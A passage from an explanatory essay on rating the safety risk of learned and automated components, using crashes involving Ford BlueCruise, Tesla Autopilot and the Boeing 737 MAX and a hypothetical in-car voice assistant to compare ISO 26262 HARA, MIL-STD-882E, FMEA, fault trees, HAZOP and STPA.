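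Engineers had therefore written a rule to compensate for uncertain perception, and the rule left the driver as the main protection against a stopped car on a fast road. People are poorly suited to that job. In a laboratory study cited by the NTSB, participants watched brief clips of road scenes. When only 1% of the scenes contained a hazard, they missed sudden, obvious hazards in 57% of trials. In a driving simulator, people who looked away for more than 1.6 seconds took about two seconds to respond to a hazard and crashed more often than those who looked away for less than 1.1 seconds.

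Experience with the system can make drivers less attentive. On a straight, quiet road it may steer and control the speed for long periods without help, which gives the driver more reason to trust it. The NTSB cites studies in which drivers using partial automation handled phones and screens more, and looked away for longer, than they did when driving manually. In an IIHS survey of owners of three makes, between 12% and 52% of owners, depending on the make, were comfortable treating their system as fully self-driving. Better instructions might not have prevented the San Antonio crash, since the evidence indicated that the driver already understood BlueCruise and its limits.

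In a statement to CNN carried by KTVZ, Ford replied that the investigation had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise" and said it would seriously consider the NTSB's recommendations. Newsday reported that the company also maintains that the system is not fully autonomous and checks that drivers are paying attention. Ford's point about equipment is consistent with the evidence, but it also describes an emergent failure, in which three people died without any part of BlueCruise having broken. The NTSB blamed both crashes mainly on the Ford drivers, citing distraction and overreliance in each case and alcohol in Philadelphia. It listed the car's inability to detect the stopped Honda as a contributing factor in San Antonio, and Ford's failure to limit BlueCruise's speed adequately as one in Philadelphia.

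### What the crash counts can show

NHTSA requires manufacturers to report certain crashes if partial automation was in use within 30 seconds of the incident. Between July 2021 and December 2025, Tesla reported 2,439 and Ford reported 35, according to the NTSB. Tesla accounted for about 85% of all reports, but the counts don't show how the two systems compare in safety, because the companies learned of crashes in different ways. Tesla learned of most of its crashes from data that its cars transmitted automatically, whereas Ford's cars did not transmit whether an airbag had deployed. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash almost two weeks later from an online forum, and of the Philadelphia crash a month later when the NTSB contacted the company. A fair comparison would also need the miles driven with each system on. Even then, a system in use shortly before a crash may not have contributed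 to it.

NHTSA upgraded its own BlueCruise investigation in January 2025. It had found 32 crashes and 2,004 reports of incidents without a crash, but these totals included other Ford models with a related hands-on system. In six of the crashes, the Ford ran into a stopped or slow-moving vehicle or another stationary object in its lane. In the reports without a crash, owners often said they were surprised that the cruise control had not slowed down for a vehicle ahead and that they had to brake hard. These are owners' allegations, but they suggest that the design limit behind the fatal crashes also affected drivers who were attentive enough to avoid a crash.

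NHTSA reached firmer conclusions about Tesla's Autopilot. It reviewed 956 crashes and found a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of the system and what it could do, as The Washington Times (2024) reported. Foreseeable driver misuse had apparently played a role in at least 13 fatal crashes, according to NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024). Tesla had recalled about two million cars in December 2023, conceding in its filing that Autopilot's controls might be "insufficient to prevent driver misuse".

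The remedy was meant to improve those controls and show drivers more clearly which mode the car was in. In April 2024 NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the remedy was adequate, listing 20 crashes that had raised concerns. Owners had to opt in to one part of the remedy and could easily reverse it. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) records that almost 99% of the recalled Teslas had received the remedy by January 2026, but that figure does not show whether their drivers became more attentive.

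### A robot at a sorting plant

In November 2023 an industrial robot killed a robotics company worker at a vegetable-sorting plant in South Gyeongsang province, South Korea. The news agency Yonhap, citing police, reported that the robot lifted boxes of peppers onto pallets. The man was checking its sensor before a test run when the arm grabbed him and pressed him against a conveyor belt. Problems with the sensor had already delayed the test by two days.

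Early press reports attributed the death to the robot's failure to distinguish the man from a box. That may be correct, but the reports do not establish whether the sensor used a trained model or why the arm could move while someone was within its reach, so the accident is not a confirmed failure of a learned component. It is relevant because a sensor installed to find boxes is a production aid, and people can easily overlook its importance for safety when it guides a machine strong enough to crush someone.

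### Three paths to harm

These accidents suggest three ways a component's output can contribute to harm: through a direct command, through people's reliance on it, and through a failure to distinguish a person from an object.

The Lynk & Co crash involved a direct command, which is the easiest path to find when tracing what a component can control. How much harm a command can do depends on the limits around it. Tesla's Actually Smart Summon feature, which lets owners move their cars short distances with a phone app, was linked to about 100 reported crashes. None caused an injury, and NHTSA closed its investigation in April 2026, according to Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates* (2026). The feature controlled the car's movement directly, but the crashes happened mainly at low speed and caused minor damage. Low speed reduces the danger,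 though a slow car can still injure a pedestrian.

Reliance is harder to trace because it develops as people use a system, and better performance can increase it. The NTSB cites research comparing two systems from the same manufacturer, in which drivers did considerably more tasks unrelated to driving with the newer system, which could steer for longer without interruption. Improving a learned component could therefore make its rare failures more dangerous, but its test score would reflect only the improvement.

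If the early reports from South Korea are right, the robot carried out a normal command on the wrong target. A list of its commands, such as "grip" and "lift", would not have revealed the danger. To find it, engineers would have had to ask what each movement could do to a person in the way. They could have answered that from the arm's strength and reach, without knowing how the sensor might fail.

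One accident can involve more than one of these paths. In Philadelphia, BlueCruise was holding the car at 72 mph while the driver relied on it, and the gaze monitor could not distinguish looking at a phone from looking at the road. An engineer could have reviewed the system's steering and speed commands one at a time, found each acceptable, and never considered where the driver would be looking.

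## How do safety standards rate a component's risk?

Car makers decide how much care a component needs through a hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA), an early step in ISO 26262. They rate hazardous events, each combining a malfunction with a driving situation, and give the component the rating of the worst event it can help cause. The rating does not depend on how likely the component is to fail. Engineers can therefore apply HARA to a learned component without knowing how often it fails, as long as they have identified the hazardous events it can help cause.

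### From the item to a hazardous event

Engineers start with the item, meaning the system or function under analysis. The first edition of ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2011) requires engineers in early development to describe the item's purpose, operating modes and known hazards, define its boundary, and state what they assume about its effects on other items.

Engineers then list the ways the item could malfunction, including any behaviour its designers did not intend. A car's headlamps might go out, fail to come on, come on at the wrong time or stay off when the driver tries to restore them. Each entry describes what the car does, whatever the cause, so "headlamps go out" covers a cracked solder joint, a programming error and a voice assistant that turns the lamps off when someone says "good night". The engineers need to know that the assistant can control the lamps, but they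 don't have to foresee the phrase.

Next they combine each malfunction with situations the car might be in, considering speed, road, weather, light and the people nearby. Losing the headlamps is a minor event in a lit car park but could kill someone on an unlit country road.

### Severity, exposure and controllability

For each event, engineers choose a class for severity (how badly people could be hurt), exposure (how often the situation arises) and controllability (whether the people involved could avoid the harm).

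| Class | Severity (S) | Exposure (E) | Controllability (C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Light or moderate injuries | Less than once a year for most drivers | At least 99% of people can usually avoid harm |
| 2 | Severe injuries, survival probable | A few times a year for most drivers | At least 90% can usually avoid harm |
| 3 | Survival uncertain, or fatal injuries | Once a month or more for an average driver | Fewer than 90% can usually avoid harm |
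| 4 | – | Almost every drive | – |

They then look up the result in the published table, which *Towards Increased Reliability by Objectification of Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment (HARA)* (Khastgir, Birrell and colleagues, 2017) reproduces. In the compact version here, each cell gives the results for C1, C2 and C3 in that order.

| | E1 | E2 | E3 | E4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | QM, QM, QM | QM, QM, QM | QM, QM, A | QM, A, B |
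| S2 | QM, QM, QM | QM, QM, A | QM, A, B | A, B, C |
| S3 | QM, QM, A | QM, A, B | A, B, C | B, C, D |

QM means ordinary quality management is enough, while A to D are the integrity levels (ASILs), with D the strictest. All 36 entries in the table can be reproduced by adding the three class numbers. A total of 7 means A, 8 means B, 9 means C and 10 means D, while anything lower means QM. Half of the entries are QM, and only one is D.

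The shortcut works rather like adding logarithms, which is equivalent to multiplying the original numbers. Risk is roughly the harm multiplied by the chance of being in the situation and the chance of failing to escape it. The controllability classes fit this pattern well, since the share of people who may fail to avoid harm rises tenfold, from up to 1% in C1 to up to 10% in C2. The exposure classes fit it loosely, and the severity classes have no numerical scale.

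Each factor also has a zero class: S0 for events that cause no injury, E0 for situations too unlikely to consider, and C0 for events that nearly anyone could control. An event in any zero class needs no ASIL, so the shortcut doesn't apply to it. For example, S3, E4 and C0 add up to 7, which would be ASIL A under the shortcut, but the event needs no ASIL because it is in C0.

### Rating the voice assistant

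Suppose engineers treat the in-car voice assistant as a media control. Its worst malfunction might be playing a loud song without warning, which could startle the driver. If the assistant can also turn off the headlamps, the engineers need to rate more events. The classes below are illustrative.

| Hazardous event | S | E | C | Sum | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loud song starts unexpectedly | 1 | 4 | 1 | 6 | QM |
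| Headlamps go out in a lit car park | 1 | 3 | 1 | 5 | QM |
| Headlamps go out on an unlit road | 3 | 3 | 2 | 8 | ASIL B |
| The same, if fewer than 90% of drivers could cope | 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 | ASIL C |

The assistant has the same software, training and accuracy in every row. Connecting it to the lamp controller raises its rating from QM to ASIL B, and one judgement about drivers raises it to ASIL C.

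Khastgir and colleagues list the tests recommended for individual pieces of software at each ASIL. One of them compares the finished code with the design model from which engineers developed it. The standard recommends this test at ASIL B and highly recommends it at ASIL C. Khastgir and colleagues note that the test adds considerable cost, and that companies feel constant pressure to reach a lower ASIL because it keeps development costs down.

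For each event rated A or above, the engineers write a safety goal, such as "the headlamps must not go out unintentionally while the car is moving in the dark". The goal has the same ASIL as the event, or the highest ASIL if it covers several events. The engineers then divide the goal into requirements and assign these to components. A software requirement can have the same ASIL as the goal or a lower one, according to NHTSA's comparison of six safety standards.

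A learned component's rating depends heavily on how the engineers divide the safety goal. If they rely on the assistant to understand every request correctly, it has to meet ASIL B, which its developers would struggle to show without a complete specification. Alternatively, the lamp controller could block any spoken request to turn off the headlamps while the car is moving. The controller would then have to meet ASIL B, and the assistant could stay at QM if the engineers also showed that its faults would not disable the controller. Lynk & Co's update after the February 2026 crash had a similar effect.

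### How a boundary can hide the hazard

The ASIL B rating depends on defining the item to include both the assistant and the lamps. Suppose a team instead draws the boundary around the assistant alone, which takes in speech and sends a short message on the car's network. The team lists "sends the wrong command" as a malfunction, but a wrong message injures nobody by itself, so the event gets S0 and needs no ASIL.

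A second team, at another supplier, analyses the lamp controller. The controller turns off the headlamps when it receives a valid "headlamps off" command, as its designers intended, so this team finds no malfunction to rate. Both analyses look complete, but neither includes the event in which a driver suddenly cannot see the road.

Engineers who followed ISO's instructions on boundaries would probably avoid this mistake, because they would have to state what they assumed about the assistant's effects on the controller. They would also have to do an impact analysis after a change to the item or its environment, which should catch an update to the lamp controller that extends an old command to more lamps. But both rules depend on someone knowing about the connection, and a supplier who sells the same assistant to several car makers may not know what each has connected to it.

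Even with a well-drawn boundary, an analysis under ISO 26262 could miss some interactions, because the standard defines malfunctioning behaviour by comparison with the design intent. NHTSA warns that this definition may leave out unsafe interactions between systems that all work as intended. It contrasts this with the US military's definition of a hazard, which covers any condition that could lead to a mishap.

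### How firm are the ratings?

Ellims and Monkhouse, two engineers at Protean Electric, had to rate a motor that fits inside a car's wheel and can pull the car to one side if it fails. In *Agonising over ASILs*, they describe how hard they found it to assign consistent classes, even though they could measure what a failure did to the car.

The severity rating depends on whether an analyst considers the worst crash or typical ones. Almost any loss of control above very low speed could kill someone, which suggests S3. In the cited British crash data, however, the two most severe levels of injury together occurred in fewer than 10% of accidents. The loud song was rated S1 and QM above, but an analyst who imagined a startled driver swerving into a lorry could choose S3. That would raise the sum to 8, and the media player would need ASIL B.

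Analysts can also lower the exposure rating by describing a situation more narrowly, which Ellims and Monkhouse call "salami slicing". Driving on an unlit road may be rated E3. Driving on an unlit road in rain, towards a bend with a cyclist just beyond it, may happen to most drivers less than once a year, which gives E1. With S3 and C2, the sum falls from 8 to 6, and the headlamp failure becomes QM. Ellims and Monkhouse note that severity tends to rise in more specific situations, which may offset some of the reduction. But the headlamp event is already in the highest severity class, so its severity rating cannot rise to offset the lower exposure rating.

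They regard controllability as the most important factor, because developers can influence it, while severity and exposure are mostly fixed for a given situation. They had good evidence about controllability for the wheel motor. Earlier research had found that drivers correct a sideways pull quickly and automatically, as they would in a gust of wind. In 89 test runs with deliberate motor faults, drivers generally reacted in under half a second, which is consistent with this reflex.

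A driver who loses the headlamps may brake by reflex, but to restore them the driver must work out what has happened and find a switch that is rarely needed because the lights are automatic. Ellims and Monkhouse warn that a response requiring thought can take a second or more, and a car at 100 km/h travels about 28 metres a second. The driver may also repeat the spoken request, as the Lynk & Co driver did without success. This favours C3 over C2, although only tests with drivers could establish whether 90% would cope.

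Such tests are hard to arrange in time because, as NHTSA notes, they should use the actual design of the controls and warnings, which often does not exist when engineers assign ASILs. In NHTSA's example, a car leaves a motorway on a tight curve with adaptive cruise control on. The radar may stop detecting the vehicle ahead, and the car may hit it. Following the standard's sample tables, NHTSA arrived at S3, E2 and either C0 or C1, which means QM. It found no clear evidence that drivers could control the situation as easily as C0 or C1 implies. The final rating could still be higher, because engineers must also consider worse situations.

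When good data are missing, NHTSA considers using severity alone the most conservative option. DO-178C, the guidance for aircraft software, takes this approach. In cars it would prevent salami slicing, but it would also put a large share of components at the top level, a problem similar to one at the South Texas nuclear plant.

Groups of experts given the same event and the same table often disagree about the rating, and Ellims and Monkhouse argue that even agreement would not be enough. The ASIL determines how rigorously developers check a component against its safety goal, and that rigour is wasted if the goal is wrong. Developers could apply every ASIL D method to the goal "carry out the driver's spoken requests correctly" and still produce a car that switches off its headlights when someone asks it to turn off all the lights.

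### Rating the protection or the software's control

To set integrity levels under IEC 61508, the parent standard of ISO 26262, engineers estimate how often a dangerous event would occur without a particular safety function, decide what rate they could tolerate, and calculate the reduction they need.

Suppose a fuel tank like the one at Buncefield would overflow once every ten years without an independent high-level switch, and the operator could tolerate one overflow every 5,000 years. The switch must reduce the risk by a factor of 500, so it may fail at most once in every 500 times it is needed. That puts it in safety integrity level (SIL) 2, which covers risk reduction by a factor of 100 to 1,000. SIL 1 covers factors of 10 to 100, and SIL 3 and SIL 4 each add another factor of ten.

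The voice assistant does not reduce any risk, so this calculation gives it no SIL. It enters the analysis as a possible cause of the dangerous event, and the SIL applies to whatever protects people from that event, such as a lamp controller that blocks the command. Engineers may leave an ordinary control system without a safety designation, but then they cannot claim a dangerous failure rate below one per 100,000 hours. This limit is useful for a learned component because it restricts how much credit engineers can take for good behaviour they cannot prove. However, they must still recognise the assistant as a possible cause, and they would have little reason to look if they read the standard as classifying components by purpose.

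The US military standard *MIL-STD-882E* addresses software more directly. For hardware, engineers combine the severity of a mishap with its probability. For software, they replace probability with the amount of control the software has, because the probability that a single software function will fail is "difficult at best" to determine and cannot be based on historical data.

Severity runs from negligible to catastrophic, and any mishap that could cause a death is catastrophic. There are five categories of control:

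- Autonomous software controls potentially dangerous hardware, and no planned safeguard can detect a dangerous command and intervene in time.
- Semi-autonomous software also controls such hardware but leaves time for an independent safety mechanism to act. This category includes displays that tell an operator to take immediate action to prevent a mishap.
- Redundant fault-tolerant software issues commands that something or someone else must complete, with independent backups for each defined hazardous condition.
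- Influential software provides safety-related information for decisions, but nobody has to act on it to avoid a mishap.
- Software with no safety impact neither controls such hardware nor supplies information that matters for safety.

A matrix combines the category with the severity to determine how rigorously engineers must analyse and test the software. The assistant would have no safety impact if it only controlled media. Once it can turn off the headlamps through a controller that obeys every command, it seems to belong in the autonomous category, even though its job is simple. An analyst might call it semi-autonomous by counting the driver's hand switch as an independent safeguard, but the driver would have to notice the darkness and react in time. This lower category would be much easier to defend if the controller blocked the command while the car was moving.

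This scheme suits learned components because engineers can determine most of the category from the wiring and the list of commands. *MIL-STD-882E* also advises them to reassess older software when they include it in a larger combination of systems. AECL's reuse of old software in the Therac-25 shows the danger of not doing so.

The order of the categories is less reliable when people share control. NHTSA cautions that semi-autonomous software is not necessarily safer than autonomous software, citing aviation cases in which operators lost track of what the automation was doing. A rating of BlueCruise would have had the same weakness if it treated the driver as an effective safeguard. Engineers may also struggle to verify early in a project that backups are independent.

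### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX is a well-documented example of a safety rating that depended on how people would respond. The aircraft had larger engines than its predecessor, and in some conditions these tended to push the nose up. Boeing added a software function called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which adjusted the horizontal tail to bring the nose down when a sensor indicated that the wing was meeting the air at too steep an angle. Engineers wrote the rules that MCAS followed, and it involved no learned component.

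Boeing rated unintended activation of MCAS in normal flight as a "major" hazard, below "hazardous" and "catastrophic", according to the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019). A major hazard might reduce the crew's control or increase their workload. For this rating, Boeing assumed that pilots would readily recognise the unwanted movement, counter it immediately and follow a memorised procedure if it continued. Boeing used these assumptions for all its models, and they were consistent with guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator.

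Boeing also tested pilots in a simulator, moving the simulated tail at the rate and for the duration that MCAS would. The pilots saw the trim wheel turn, felt the control column become heavier and noticed the nose drop. But the test did not include the faults that might cause MCAS to activate. It left out the shaking control column and the airspeed and altitude warnings that a faulty angle sensor would also cause. In March 2016 Boeing decided to revise MCAS to improve the aircraft's behaviour near a stall at low speed. Pilots evaluated the hazards again, and the rating did not change.

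On 29 October 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. One of its two angle sensors had been reading about 20 degrees higher than the other. MCAS lowered the nose more than 20 times in six minutes, and the crew countered all but the last few. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed after a similar fault, killing 157 people.

On the first aircraft's previous flight, a different Lion Air crew had faced the same sensor fault. They eventually switched off the electric trim, turned it back on, saw the problem return and switched it off again, then completed the flight. The NTSB found that the crews' responses on all three flights, including this one, differed from Boeing's assumptions. Someone who knew only that this flight landed safely might have concluded that pilots could control the hazard.

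The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how several simultaneous alerts could affect pilots' responses. Its report relied on preliminary accident findings, and the agency said in an announcement that it had not analysed the accident pilots' actions. The evidence still shows a clear gap in the rating, because Boeing had tested whether pilots could handle the unwanted movement by itself, but the crews faced it together with everything else the faulty sensor had caused.

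Because of this rating, Boeing had to show only that the systems supporting MCAS met the requirements for a major hazard. The NTSB recommended that the FAA require manufacturers to consider all the alerts that could accompany a failure whenever they assume that pilots will respond immediately and correctly.

A test of the voice assistant could have the same weakness. If an experimenter turned off the headlamps with a hidden switch while the assistant worked normally, most drivers might get them back on by asking the assistant. The test would support C2 or even C1, but it would leave out the case in which the assistant turns off the lamps and then fails to restore them.

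### The next edition of ISO 26262

The current edition is ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), which ISO confirmed in 2024 while preparing a replacement. National standards bodies are now voting on parts of the third edition. The 12-week vote on the draft covering supporting processes, ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2026), opened on 14 October 2026 and should close in early January 2027. The vote on the hardware part opened the same day. According to a project listing for ISO, the part that contains HARA will be renamed from "Concept phase" to "Product development at the item level".

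In an early forecast, *What to Expect with Version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024), the certification company UL put publication in 2027 and listed artificial intelligence among the subjects that needed updates. The drafts on supporting processes and hardware still cover hazards caused by malfunctioning behaviour and exclude how well a system performs when it works as designed. An assistant that correctly obeys "turn off all lights" on a dark road would therefore probably still fall under a separate standard on the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF).

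## What do FMEA, fault trees, HAZOP and STPA say about the same component?

Engineers can rate a hazardous event only after somebody has thought of it. Four methods help them find such events and work out which components can cause them:

- Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) works upward from each way a part can fail to its consequences.
- Fault tree analysis (FTA) works downward from an unwanted event to the combinations of causes that produce it.
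- In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a team applies guide words such as "no", "more" and "late" to each intended behaviour.
- System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) looks for commands that are unsafe in some context, even when nothing has failed.

*Hazard analysis methods of digital I&C systems* (Teikari, 2014) explains that engineers invented FMEA, fault trees and HAZOP decades ago for mechanical and electrical equipment and later extended them to software. STPA is newer, and its developers had complex software in mind from the start.

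The voice assistant is a useful test case for all four methods, provided the car stays the same throughout. The lamp controller carries out every command from the assistant, including "headlamps off" and "headlamps on", even while the car is moving. As in the earlier car-park example, "headlamps off" also overrides the light sensor.

### FMEA

FMEA began in 1949 as a procedure for US weapons systems, and NASA used it in the Apollo programme, according to *Extending and Automating a Systems-Theoretic Hazard Analysis for Requirements Generation and Analysis* (Thomas, 2012). A team starts with a diagram of the system and a list of what each part should do. The team then lists each part's failure modes, or the ways it can fail to do its job. For each failure mode, the team traces the effects on the system, looks for causes and decides what to change.

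A valve has few failure modes. It can stick open, stick shut or leak. Teikari warns that nobody generally knows the failure modes of software, so analysts usually have to describe them at the level of whole functions. They can still list the voice assistant's failure modes at that level because it has a fixed set of outputs. Suppose there are 20 commands. For each one, the assistant could send it when nobody has asked for anything, fail to send it when asked, or send a different command in its place. That makes 20 + 20 + (20 × 19), or 420 failure modes. An analyst can cut this to 40 by recording only which command was wrongly sent or wrongly missing.

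One of those 40 entries would be "sends 'headlamps off' when the driver did not ask for it", which covers the "good night" case without mentioning the phrase.

The team then scores each failure mode from 1 to 10 on three scales, described in training slides from AIAG and VDA (2019), the US and German car industry bodies behind a joint FMEA handbook. Severity measures how bad the effect is, and occurrence measures how often the cause is likely to arise. A detection score of 10 means that the developers are very unlikely to catch the problem. Traditionally, teams multiplied the three scores to get a risk priority number (RPN) and dealt with the failure modes with the highest RPNs first.

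The scores in this example are illustrative.

| Failure mode | Effect on a dark road | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | RPN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plays the wrong song | Driver is annoyed | 2 | 8 | 7 | 112 |
| Sends "headlamps off" instead of "cabin lamps off" | Driver cannot see the road | 10 | 2 | 5 | 100 |
| Ignores "cabin lamps off" | Driver repeats the request | 2 | 8 | 2 | 32 |

A team that worked strictly down the list would improve the choice of songs before protecting the headlamps. If the team gave the headlamp failure an occurrence score of 3 instead of 2, the RPN would rise to 150 and the order would reverse. The ranking depends on a one-point difference in a guess about how often a learned component will make a mistake that its developers may never have seen.

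The multiplication is also hard to justify because the scores are ranks. An occurrence score of 8 does not mean that something happens four times as often as it would with a score of 2. Very different problems can also have the same RPN. AIAG and VDA illustrate this with an RPN of 80. There are 21 combinations of scores that produce it, with severities ranging from 1 to 10. In an example from Quality Digest (2020), a defect that can kill a customer but rarely escapes inspection (10 × 8 × 3) and an annoying defect that usually escapes (3 × 8 × 10) both score 240.

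According to Quality Digest, car companies already required attention to any failure mode with a severity of 9 or 10, whatever its RPN, so a careful team would not have ignored the headlamps. In 2019 the joint handbook replaced the RPN with an "action priority" that gives most weight to severity, then occurrence, then detection. SAE International's *J1739* (2021), another FMEA standard, now uses the same approach. Bioprocess Online's *Is It Time To Say Goodbye To FMEA Risk Priority Number (RPN)* explains that if the priority is high, the team must find a suitable action or improve its controls.

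Putting severity first helps only if the severity score is right. A team that drew the boundary around the assistant alone, as in the HARA example, might give "wrong command sent" a severity of 3 instead of 10. With the other scores unchanged, the RPN would be 30, the lowest in the table, and an action priority would be based on the same wrong score.

FMEA has two other gaps. According to Thomas's 2012 report, analysts consider one failure at a time, so they can miss harm that occurs only when several failures combine. They also start from failures, so the worksheet has no row for harm caused by a component that performs its function, such as an assistant that correctly obeys a driver's command to "turn off all the lights" on a dark road.

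### Fault tree analysis

Bell Laboratories developed fault tree analysis in 1961 to study how the Minuteman missile might launch by accident. Analysts put one unwanted event at the top of a diagram and then ask what could cause it. An OR gate means any one of the causes below it is enough, while an AND gate means all of them must occur. Analysts continue downward until they reach basic events, which they decide not to break down further.

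Teikari gives the example of two pumps, either of which can fill a tank alone. Each pump has four possible faults, and the water supply fails only if both pumps fail. Any fault in pump A combined with any fault in pump B will cut off the water, so there are 4 × 4 = 16 such pairs. Each pair is a minimal cut set, which NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002) defines as the smallest combination of basic events that results in the top event.

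For the car, the top event is "headlamps off while the car is moving in the dark". Movement and darkness are normal conditions, so the analyst takes them as given and looks for reasons the lamps might be off.

| Letter | Basic event |
|---|---|
| P | The headlamps lose power |
| C | A fault in the lamp controller turns them off |
| V | The assistant sends "headlamps off" while the car is moving in the dark |
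| H | The driver turns them off by hand while the car is moving in the dark |
| S | The light sensor fails to detect that it is dark |
| K | Someone turned the headlamps off in a lit car park, and the override is still in force |
| M | The driver does not turn them on by hand |

The first four events are each enough to cause the top event. The light sensor's failure and the car-park override matter only if the driver also fails to turn on the lamps. In logical form, the tree is:

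Headlamps off = P OR C OR V OR H OR ((S OR K) AND M)

Multiplying out the brackets gives six minimal cut sets: P, C, V and H alone, S with M, and K with M. NASA treats a single-event set as a likely weak link that deserves attention. By that test, the voice assistant is a likely weak link, as are the power supply and the lamp controller, even though the assistant performs no safety function. The tree shows that V can cause the top event on its own, but not how often V will happen.

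V covers every reason the assistant might send the command, including "good night", a misheard request for the reading lamp, and a correctly understood request to turn off all the lights. The lamp controller then has what fault tree analysts call a "command fault", meaning that it works properly but at the wrong time, because it received a wrong or untimely signal. K is not a fault, since people often turn off their lamps in a car park. Fault trees can therefore include normal behaviour, but analysts include only the causes they consider credible, and someone looking for things that break may not think to include normal behaviour.

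The wording of the top event also affects the result. Suppose the analyst changes it to "headlamps off for more than three seconds while the car is moving in the dark". The driver might now have time to restore the lamps, so V alone would no longer cause the top event without a second event, such as "the driver does not restore the lamps within three seconds". The assistant would look less critical, although the car had not changed. The two events might be linked, because a driver who has just used the assistant may ask it to turn the lamps back on, and it may misunderstand again, as apparently happened in the Lynk & Co crash. NASA warns that a shared cause can defeat apparent redundancy.

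Suppose the analyst does not know that the assistant can control the headlamps. V disappears, and K covers only the hand switch. The new tree has five minimal cut sets. Its logic is still correct, and nothing in the diagram or the algebra shows that a cause is missing.

Thomas's 2012 report criticises fault tree analysis for including no standard model of the system. Analysts normally rely on the model in their heads, so nobody can check that they have found every cause. In one of the report's two aviation examples, a fault tree for a collision avoidance system left out the air traffic controller failing to notice a displayed alert. In the other, a tree for a procedure that depended on the speeds of two aircraft included an incorrect speed check but not the controller skipping the check. Trained analysts can therefore miss fairly simple causes, though two examples are too few to show how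 often they do.

Analysts can reduce the risk by moving down the tree in small steps. Going straight from "headlamps off" to "blown fuse" misses the assistant. If analysts first write "the lamp controller receives a command to turn them off", they have to ask what can send that command, and they can find the answer in the design of the car's network.

With suitable data, analysts can estimate the probability of the top event. If the basic events are independent, they multiply the probabilities within each minimal cut set and, when the results are small, add them up. Teikari recommends skipping this step for software because software is deterministic and either correct or incorrect. That argument is too strong for the assistant, because drivers' speech varies, so even an unchanging program could turn off the headlamps at some average rate. But skipping the step is sensible early in development,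 when nobody has a trustworthy figure for V.

### HAZOP

Imperial Chemical Industries developed HAZOP in 1964 to examine chemical plants, according to Thomas (2013). A team from different disciplines starts with a design and a statement of what each part should do. The team combines guide words with features of the design to produce deviations. For example, "more" and "flow" give "too much flow". For each deviation, the team asks what would follow, what could cause it and whether the existing safeguards are good enough. Teikari notes that this usually takes several weeks of meetings.

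Suppose the team states the assistant's intended behaviour as "switch off the named lamp".

| Guide word | What happens instead | Possible consequence |
|---|---|---|
| No | The named lamp stays on | The driver repeats the request |
| More | Every lamp on the car goes off | The driver cannot see the road |
| Part of | Only one of two named lamps goes off | Minor annoyance |
| As well as | The named lamp goes off and the controller stops using the light sensor | The headlamps stay off when the car reaches a dark road |
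| Reverse | The named lamp comes on | Glare inside the car |
| Other than | The headlamps go off instead of the reading lamp | The driver cannot see the road |
| Early | The assistant acts before the driver finishes saying "headlamps off when we park" | The driver cannot see the road |
| Late | The headlamps go off after the car has left a lit car park | The driver cannot see the road |

"Other than" leads directly to the case in which the wrong lamp goes off, and "more" to the case in which every lamp goes off. "As well as" can reveal the car-park problem, in which the assistant and the controller both work as designed. HAZOP can therefore find problems that don't involve broken parts, and Thomas's dissertation praises it for often finding causes beyond component failures. The guide words also help with a learned component because they describe how the result can differ from the intention,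 so the team can identify "the wrong lamp goes off" without explaining what in the training data might cause it.

In a HAZOP, the choice of design intention matters as much as the guide words. If the team writes the intention as "return the command that best matches the speech", the guide word "other than" produces only "returns a different command". To judge whether that deviation is hazardous, somebody would still have to know what each command does to the car.

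If the driver asks the assistant to turn off all the lights and it does, it fulfils the intention exactly, so no guide word needs to apply. A perceptive team might still question whether the assistant should obey that request on a dark road, but they would have to challenge the intention instead of looking for departures from it.

For software, analysts often replace the short guide words with longer phrases. Teikari describes a set that includes "Function is executed in incorrect operating mode". This phrase could lead a team to ask whether the assistant should accept "headlamps off" while the car is being driven. But if the design has no separate modes for parked and moving, the team may consider the phrase irrelevant.

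The workload can grow quickly. Teikari describes how engineers in a South Korean project analysed the software of a reactor protection system, which shuts down a nuclear reactor when a measurement goes out of range. For a single hazard, a failure to send the shutdown signal, they had 20 questions to apply to each of 19 software modules, or 380 checks. They found that one module handled an impossibly low sensor reading only after completing all its other logic. They judged that this did not affect safety but made the system harder to operate.

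In the same project, the engineers took the hazards from an FMEA of the whole system, used HAZOP to find the parts of the software most likely to contain defects, and then planned fault trees to locate the errors precisely. This is a sensible division of labour, but each stage was limited by the one before. If the FMEA had missed a hazard, the engineers would have had no reason to look for its causes in the later analyses.

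HAZOP also tends to come late. According to Thomas's dissertation, it requires a fairly detailed design, and by then many important decisions are hard to reverse. Teams may add a warning or a protective device when an earlier analysis could have led them to leave out the headlamp command.

### STPA

The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) treats safety as a control problem. On this view, accidents happen when the people and machines that control a system let it enter a dangerous state, whether or not anything has broken. In STPA's four steps, analysts define the losses and hazards, draw the control structure, identify unsafe commands, and explain how those commands could come about.

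Losses are the outcomes people want to prevent. For the car, the main one is death or injury. One hazard is "the car is moving in the dark without enough light for the driver to see the road". Leveson and Thomas advise analysts not to name components at this stage, so "headlamp failure" would be a poor description of the hazard.

In the second step, analysts draw a diagram of who or what can command each part of the system and what information comes back. Controllers with more authority go nearer the top.

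| Controller | What it controls | Commands | Information it receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver | Assistant | Spoken requests | Spoken replies |
| Driver | Lamp controller | Positions of the hand switch | View of the road |
| Assistant | Lamp controller | "Headlamps off", "headlamps on", "cabin lamps off" | Driver's speech |
| Lamp controller | Lamps | Power on, power off | Outside light level |

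In the third row, the assistant can turn off the headlamps, but the design gives it no information about whether the car is moving or whether it is dark. Leveson and Thomas note that just drawing the structure can expose flaws of this kind, in which a controller lacks the information it needs to choose a safe command.

Next, analysts consider four ways in which each command could be unsafe.
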